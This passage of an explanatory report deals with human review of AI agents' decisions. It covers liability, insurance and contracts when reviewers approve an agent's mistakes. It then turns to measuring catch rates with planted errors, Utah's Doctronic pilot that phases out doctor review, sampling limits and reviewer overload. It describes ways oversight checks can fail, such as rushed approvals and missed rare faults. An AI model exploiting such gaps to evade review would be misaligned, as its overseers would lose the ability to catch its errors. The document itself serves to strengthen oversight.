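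None of these participants heard expert witnesses or debated the case with other jurors, and many real claims settle before trial. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of verdicts, but the experiments show how small changes to a story can shift blame.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract can set out in advance who repays whom. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, and a liability cap limits how much a party has to pay. Suppose a review service caps its liability at a year's fees. If the association spends 6,000 dollars a year on reviews and a run of wrong refusals costs it 50,000, it can recover at most 6,000. Some services promise even less, such as redoing the review or giving a credit.

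The cap doesn't bind the tenants, who never agreed to it. They can still claim their full losses from the association. For injuries that the EU directive covers, a manufacturer can't limit by contract what it owes the injured person.

The association should ask each party to cover what it controls. The review service can promise to verify identities, test accuracy and keep reviewers' answers separate. The agent's vendor can promise that the software won't act without an approval. An indemnity from a freelancer who earns 10 dollars an hour is nearly worthless, and asking for one would be unfair if the freelancer had no say over the workload or the evidence.

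JPMorgan's terms make customers responsible for losses caused by their AI agents, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Under such terms, if the association's agent pays the wrong contractor, the association may have to recover the money itself.

Lawyers' and engineers' professional liability policies cover negligent work, but often only if the policy is still in force when the claim is made. If the engineer retires and cancels the policy, a ceiling collapse four years later may be uninsured. The contract should require the engineer to keep cover for several years after the work. It should not require the engineer to guarantee perfect plans, because insurers often exclude promises that go beyond ordinary professional care, so the guarantee could reduce the insurance available to the association.

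AI exclusions have added another gap in insurance cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for other policies, including professional ones, that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under such wording, an engineer could lose cover for the plans that the association's agent helped to draw.

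Not all policies have these exclusions, and a few insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors. Reed Smith advises companies facing the new EU rules to review their product, cyber and technology policies. The association should ask its own insurer and each professional's insurer to state in writing whether the policy would pay if an AI agent proposed a decision, a person approved it, and the decision injured a tenant.

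### One mix-up at all four tiers

Suppose the agent confuses the records for flat 12 and flat 21, and reviewers at every tier approve the result. The table gives the likely legal position in the United States, although details vary by state and contract.

| Tier and result | Who pays | Who can be disciplined | What evidence decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened check: flat 12's 40-dollar refund goes to flat 21 | The association pays flat 12 and may try to recover the money from flat 21 | Nobody professionally; the clerk may lose work | Whether the clerk could see the flat number on the payment, and how often the clerk misses such errors |
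| Multi-person agreement: flat 12 loses hardship relief because of flat 21's income | The association restores the relief and covers losses it caused; the review service repays whatever the contract allows | Nobody professionally; an employer may discipline its clerks | Each clerk's original answer, the documents each opened, and the workload |
| Registered professional sign-off: the association sues flat 12 for flat 21's arrears | The association bears its wasted costs and any costs the court awards the tenant; the lawyer or their insurer may have to repay it | The lawyer | The agreed scope of review, and whether the lawyer opened the lease and the ledger |
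| Licensed seal: the plans for flat 12 use flat 21's survey, and the ceiling falls on a tenant | The engineer, the association and possibly the builder, with their insurers | The engineer | The record of the site visit, the source of the survey, the calculations and the sealed version |

The association appears in every row. A higher tier adds a professional, who usually has more insurance than a clerk. The professional may owe the association money, but only if they were responsible for checking the fact that turned out to be wrong. If the lawyer had agreed in writing to rely on a clerk's match between the tenant and the ledger, the association would have a much weaker claim against the lawyer.

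In the last row, the beam was too weak because flat 12 has another flat above it, while flat 21 is on the top floor. Suppose the injured tenant's losses are 400,000 dollars, and a court finds the engineer 60% responsible and the association 40%. The engineer has 200,000 dollars of insurance and no other money. Some states let the tenant collect the full amount from either party, so the association has to cover whatever the engineer's insurance doesn't, which here is 200,000 dollars. Other states hold each party to its own share, so the association pays 160,000 dollars and the tenant gets 40,000 dollars less than the court awarded.

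In the EU, the tenant in the last row could also claim against the agent's manufacturer if a software defect caused the mix-up. The other three errors cause mainly financial loss, so the directive would rarely help.

### When the reviewer's own tool supplies the error

Suppose the agent drafts the court claim correctly, but the lawyer's AI research tool gives the wrong notice period. The lawyer trusts it, changes the date and files too early, and the court dismisses the claim. The lawyer should answer to the association for the wasted costs, because a competent lawyer would have read the statute. In California, AB 316 applies to anyone who used the AI, so the lawyer could not argue that the tool autonomously caused the loss. The lawyer could try to recover from the tool's vendor, but the vendor's terms probably exclude liability for most of the loss.

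If a clerk secretly asks a chatbot about claim 2207 and the chatbot repeats the agent's mistake, the association still owes the tenant relief. The association may have a legal claim against the review service if their contract required the service to prevent or disclose such use. The chatbot's developer is unlikely to owe anyone anything, because it never agreed to check hardship claims.

The association's position is weaker if it supplied the tool and told clerks to follow it. In that case, the clerks had no authority to reach a different answer, so the blame should go to whoever chose the tool and set the rule.

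An engineer who seals plans remains responsible for them even if the calculation software gave the wrong load. But if a ceiling built to those plans injures a tenant in the EU and the software was defective, its manufacturer may also be liable. If so, the engineer's failure to notice the error wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the tenant.

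## Measuring whether the checks work and changing the level

A deployer can measure how well a check works by planting known errors among the agent's proposals and counting how many the reviewers stop. The result helps the deployer decide whether to check fewer decisions or strengthen the check again. Utah, for example, plans to check fewer of the prescriptions that an AI system renews. Approval and agreement rates are easier to collect, but neither measures how many errors get through.

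### Planted errors

Suppose the housing association plants 100 wrong refunds among its agent's proposals over several months, and the clerks stop 80 of them. The best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but luck affects the count. The standard error of the estimate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. Going about two standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of 72% to 88%. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 71% to 87%. If the agent gets 50 refunds in 1,000 wrong, the clerks could therefore be missing anywhere from about 7 to 14 of them.

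If the clerks catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the interval runs from 58% to 92%, which is too wide to tell a good check from a poor one. If they catch 320 of 400, it narrows to between 76% and 84%.

Planted errors can test the whole arrangement, including the request form, the software and the workload, whereas the known-answer items used in recruitment test only a person. The association should insert each error where the agent's proposals enter the system, so that it passes through the automatic checks and reaches a clerk in the usual form. As with the lawyer's planted claims, the software must block any planted refund that everyone misses.

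The planted errors also need to resemble the agent's real mistakes. Changing a refund from 40 dollars to 4,000 tests little more than whether the clerk looks at the amount. The association could copy past mistakes, such as paying the wrong tenant, and count each kind separately. If 80 of the planted errors are wrong amounts and 20 are wrong tenants, clerks with an overall catch rate of 80% could be catching 95% of the wrong amounts but only 20% of the wrong tenants.

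If finding more errors makes reviewers more careful, the catch rate measured with planted errors may hold only while the planting continues, which is a good reason to keep planting errors.

### Approval and agreement rates

Suppose a reviewer approves 91% of an agent's proposals and catches half of its errors. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer wrongly stops 8% of the correct proposals, about 1% of the approved proposals are wrong. If the agent is wrong 15% of the time and the reviewer wrongly stops only 2% of the correct proposals, the approval rate is the same, but about 8% of the approved proposals are wrong.

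### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Planted errors cover only the mistakes that someone has imagined. To find others, the association can have a senior colleague judge a random sample of approved decisions again, with more time and without seeing the agent's answer or the clerk's. If the colleague reviews 300 approved hardship refusals and finds 6 wrong, the residual error rate is about 2%, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 4.3%. The sample has to include decisions that nobody disputed, because a colleague who looks only at the clerk's objections will find false alarms but no missed errors.

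Time per case is easier to measure, but it is mainly useful for catching reviews that are too fast to be real, such as when reviewers spend a median of 40 seconds on a check that should take ten minutes.

Tracking outcomes can reveal errors that every reviewer missed. The association can count successful appeals, dismissed court claims and refunds it has to recover. But these figures arrive late, and some tenants never appeal. Phoning 30 randomly chosen tenants three months after a refusal would reach people who didn't complain.

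### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's agreement with the health technology company Doctronic is an unusually well-documented plan to reduce human review in stages. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including blood pressure medicines and antidepressants, but not controlled substances. It verifies the patient's identity and prescription and asks about side effects, symptoms and other medicines. It then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

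The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
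| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Afterwards |

Other accounts of the first threshold differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which draws on a Politico report, and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* both describe review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients in total, and a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), gives the same figure. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 reviews. Under the agreement, the first 250 patients might include only a few who take a blood thinner.

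After phase one, doctors can still find mistakes in the AI's renewals, but they can't stop those renewals from reaching the pharmacy. The agreement also protects doctors from state discipline merely for being named as the prescriber on the AI's renewals. So in phase three, a doctor's name on a prescription would provide much less assurance than registered professional sign-off.

### The first five months

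According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they asked for more information instead, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewers considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

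The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) calls the review "very reasonable". The results are encouraging, but the 97% is less impressive than it seems. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals, and the first doctor would question about 65 of them. The second doctor would accept about 43 of those, leaving 22 that both doctors questioned. The second doctors never saw the other 655, some of which they would surely have questioned. This reverses the two-clerk rule for hardship refusals, because one doctor's approval outweighs another's objection.

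The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the company that wants less review supplied the evidence for reducing it. They weren't necessarily lenient, and they questioned nearly one recommendation in ten. The state has since begun an independent review, which is a much better basis for a decision.

Agreement between doctors and the AI also doesn't show that their decisions were accurate, because the doctors judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention a recent diagnosis of kidney disease, the AI and the doctor can both approve an unsuitable drug. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, notes that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the AI judges a file much as a doctor would, but it doesn't test whether the file is complete.

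The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) discussed this problem in a memo on 6 May. Doctronic's AI can consult a record of drugs dispensed by pharmacies, but that record lacks laboratory results, new diagnoses and doctors' notes. The office decided not to require access to full health records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and that the company record why any patients decline.

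That is a reasonable compromise on access, but it doesn't show whether the approved renewals are correct. A direct test would be to have independent doctors review the full records of a random sample of patients whose renewals the AI recommended and the first reviewer approved, and count how many renewals the doctors would change.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects or new interactions, and that without these checks, patients may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

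The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a licensed doctor still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that phase two would begin only after phase one had shown "consistent safety".

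This is a good answer to the call for immediate suspension but a poor one to the board's wider concern, because the pilot aims to remove the review that officials relied on to call it safe. The American College of Physicians (2026) made the stronger objection in June that agreement rates alone don't establish that the system is safe without a doctor. It wants independent evidence on whether the AI misses significant problems and warns that automation bias could affect the reviewers.

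The state has less evidence on outcomes. After about three months, it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. But the agreement requires Doctronic to report only harm it learns of, so a patient who falls ill and goes to a hospital with no connection to Doctronic might never be counted.

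The state did tighten some conditions. Its May memo proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and asking patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal. Any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. The memo also proposed requiring current laboratory results for the blood thinners, although it had earlier stated that the permitted list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The later slides report that the state removed one drug and clarified the process for others.

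Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months and that the state and the board had formed a joint working group. The agreement runs for 12 months from late October 2025 and can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

### What 250 cases without harm can establish

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no harmful error. If the true rate of harmful errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is

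(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 250 cases, it gives 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. An error rate just below 1.2% is still compatible with a perfect record in those cases, and would mean nearly 120 harmful errors over 10,000 renewals.

The table gives the upper limit, at 95% confidence, for different numbers of cases.

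| Cases reviewed | Upper limit if reviewers find no error | Upper limit if they find one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.38% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every harmful error. If they catch only 80%, a clean record of 250 cases is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. Some of those cases may also be irrelevant to the question being tested. If the AI recommends renewal for only 72% of 250 requests, only 180 test whether its approvals are safe, and the limit is 1.7% even if reviewers catch every error. If 10 of the patients take a blood thinner, for which a mistake could be most serious, a clean record for those 10 is consistent with an error rate of up to 26%.

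A fair comparison would use the error rate of ordinary renewals, not zero. According to Utah's memo, doctors often approve ordinary renewals with little individual review, but precise national data on this are limited. So nobody can yet say whether 1.2% would be better or worse than normal practice.

### What a sample will miss

Suppose 50 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and the association reviews a random 10%. The sample should include about five of the errors, and will usually include between two and nine. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they review will find about four of the five, but they won't see the about 45 errors outside the sample.

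A sample also often misses a rare fault. If a mistake in the rules for one drug causes five wrong renewals, a 10% sample will include none of them 59% of the time, and a 5% sample will include none 77% of the time.

Reviewing a larger share of the risky cases helps. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 decisions are high-risk. Reviewers check all 400 and find 4 errors, then check 5% of the remaining 9,600 and find 1. At that sampling rate, 1 error represents about 20, so the estimated total is 24. This estimate is very rough because most of it is based on a single error.

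### When to relax a check

The association should decide in advance what evidence would justify a weaker check. It can choose the highest error rate it would accept and divide 3 by that rate to get the number of error-free cases it needs. If it would accept 1% for refunds, 300 error-free cases are enough. If it would accept only 0.1% for hardship refusals, it needs 3,000. At 200 refusals a year, that would take 15 years, so it should keep the full check on refusals.

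If reviewers find an error during the test, the association should fix the cause and extend the test, but continuing until the number of clean cases looks good would make the result meaningless. As with scoring the stakes, someone who gains nothing from the result should do the measuring.

Utah's agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as the agreement rate and the share of patients who ask for a doctor, but sets no pass marks. The standard of "consistent safety" leaves the decision to officials' judgement, much as Garfield.Law's plan to start sampling depended on its founder's confidence. Some judgement is unavoidable, but a pass mark set beforehand is harder to relax when the company and the state both want the pilot to succeed.

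The association can also relax a check in stages, as Utah plans to. Reviewing decisions after they are carried out is a sensible middle stage for refunds, because the association can usually recover the money, but not for removing a wall, which is hard to undo.

### When to strengthen it again

A new model version should return the agent to full review, as with the refunds, but the association can shorten that review by first testing the new version on past cases with known answers. Even small adjustments can matter. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the system approved every request on which doctors considered it too cautious, approvals would rise from about 720 to 807 per 1,000 requests, and the added approvals would probably be the hardest cases to judge. Regular updates are expected under the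 agreement, but it has no rule for returning to an earlier phase after an update.

Full review should also resume when a new type of case appears, but only for that type. If the association starts accepting rent from a benefits office, thousands of correct refunds on card payments are little evidence of how the agent will handle the new payments.

A missed planted error needs more thought, because reviewers who catch 80% of errors will miss one in five. The association could strengthen the check immediately if a reviewer misses an error that would cause serious harm, such as a court claim against the wrong tenant. For lesser errors, it could wait for a pattern. Reviewers with an 80% catch rate will miss 8 or more of 20 planted errors only about 3% of the time, so 8 misses would be a reasonable trigger.

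The association should then add a second reviewer, recheck recent approvals by whoever missed the errors, and look for the cause. The reviewer may need training, or the request may have lacked the evidence. As in Kang's scheme for AI-written code, the association should strengthen a check immediately and relax it slowly.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Agents can produce work faster than people can check it. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that software developers who used AI roughly doubled their output. Unless review capacity doubles too, the extra work has to wait or get less attention.

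Suppose a clerk can check 12 contractor invoices an hour, at five minutes each. If invoices arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait in hours:

arrivals per hour ÷ (capacity per hour × (capacity per hour − arrivals per hour))

| Invoices per hour | Average wait before the check begins |
|---|---|
| 6 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 25 minutes |
| 11 | 55 minutes |
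| 11.5 | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| 12 or more | The queue keeps growing |

If the agent doubles its output from 10 invoices an hour to 20, the queue grows by about 8 an hour and reaches 64 by the end of an eight-hour day. The clerk could keep up by spending three minutes on each invoice instead of five. Approving is also quicker than objecting, because an objection needs a reason and usually leads to more work. A manager who watches only waiting times and approval rates might think the service had improved, even if the clerk was catching a smaller share of errors. Planting errors in the queue would reveal any such fall.

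Doctors already face this problem. Utah's memo describes ordinary renewals that wait in a queue until a covering clinician approves them, with limited attention to recent test results. Low prices add pressure to review quickly. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, the whole fee would cover only 96 seconds of review.

A backlog shouldn't be the reason for relaxing a check on serious decisions, because it isn't evidence that the agent has become safer. The association can hire more reviewers, limit how many proposals the agent makes, or openly stop checking some of the small ones. With 160 invoices a day and time for 96 careful five-minute reviews, the clerk could check the 60 largest before payment and a random 36 of the other 100 afterwards.
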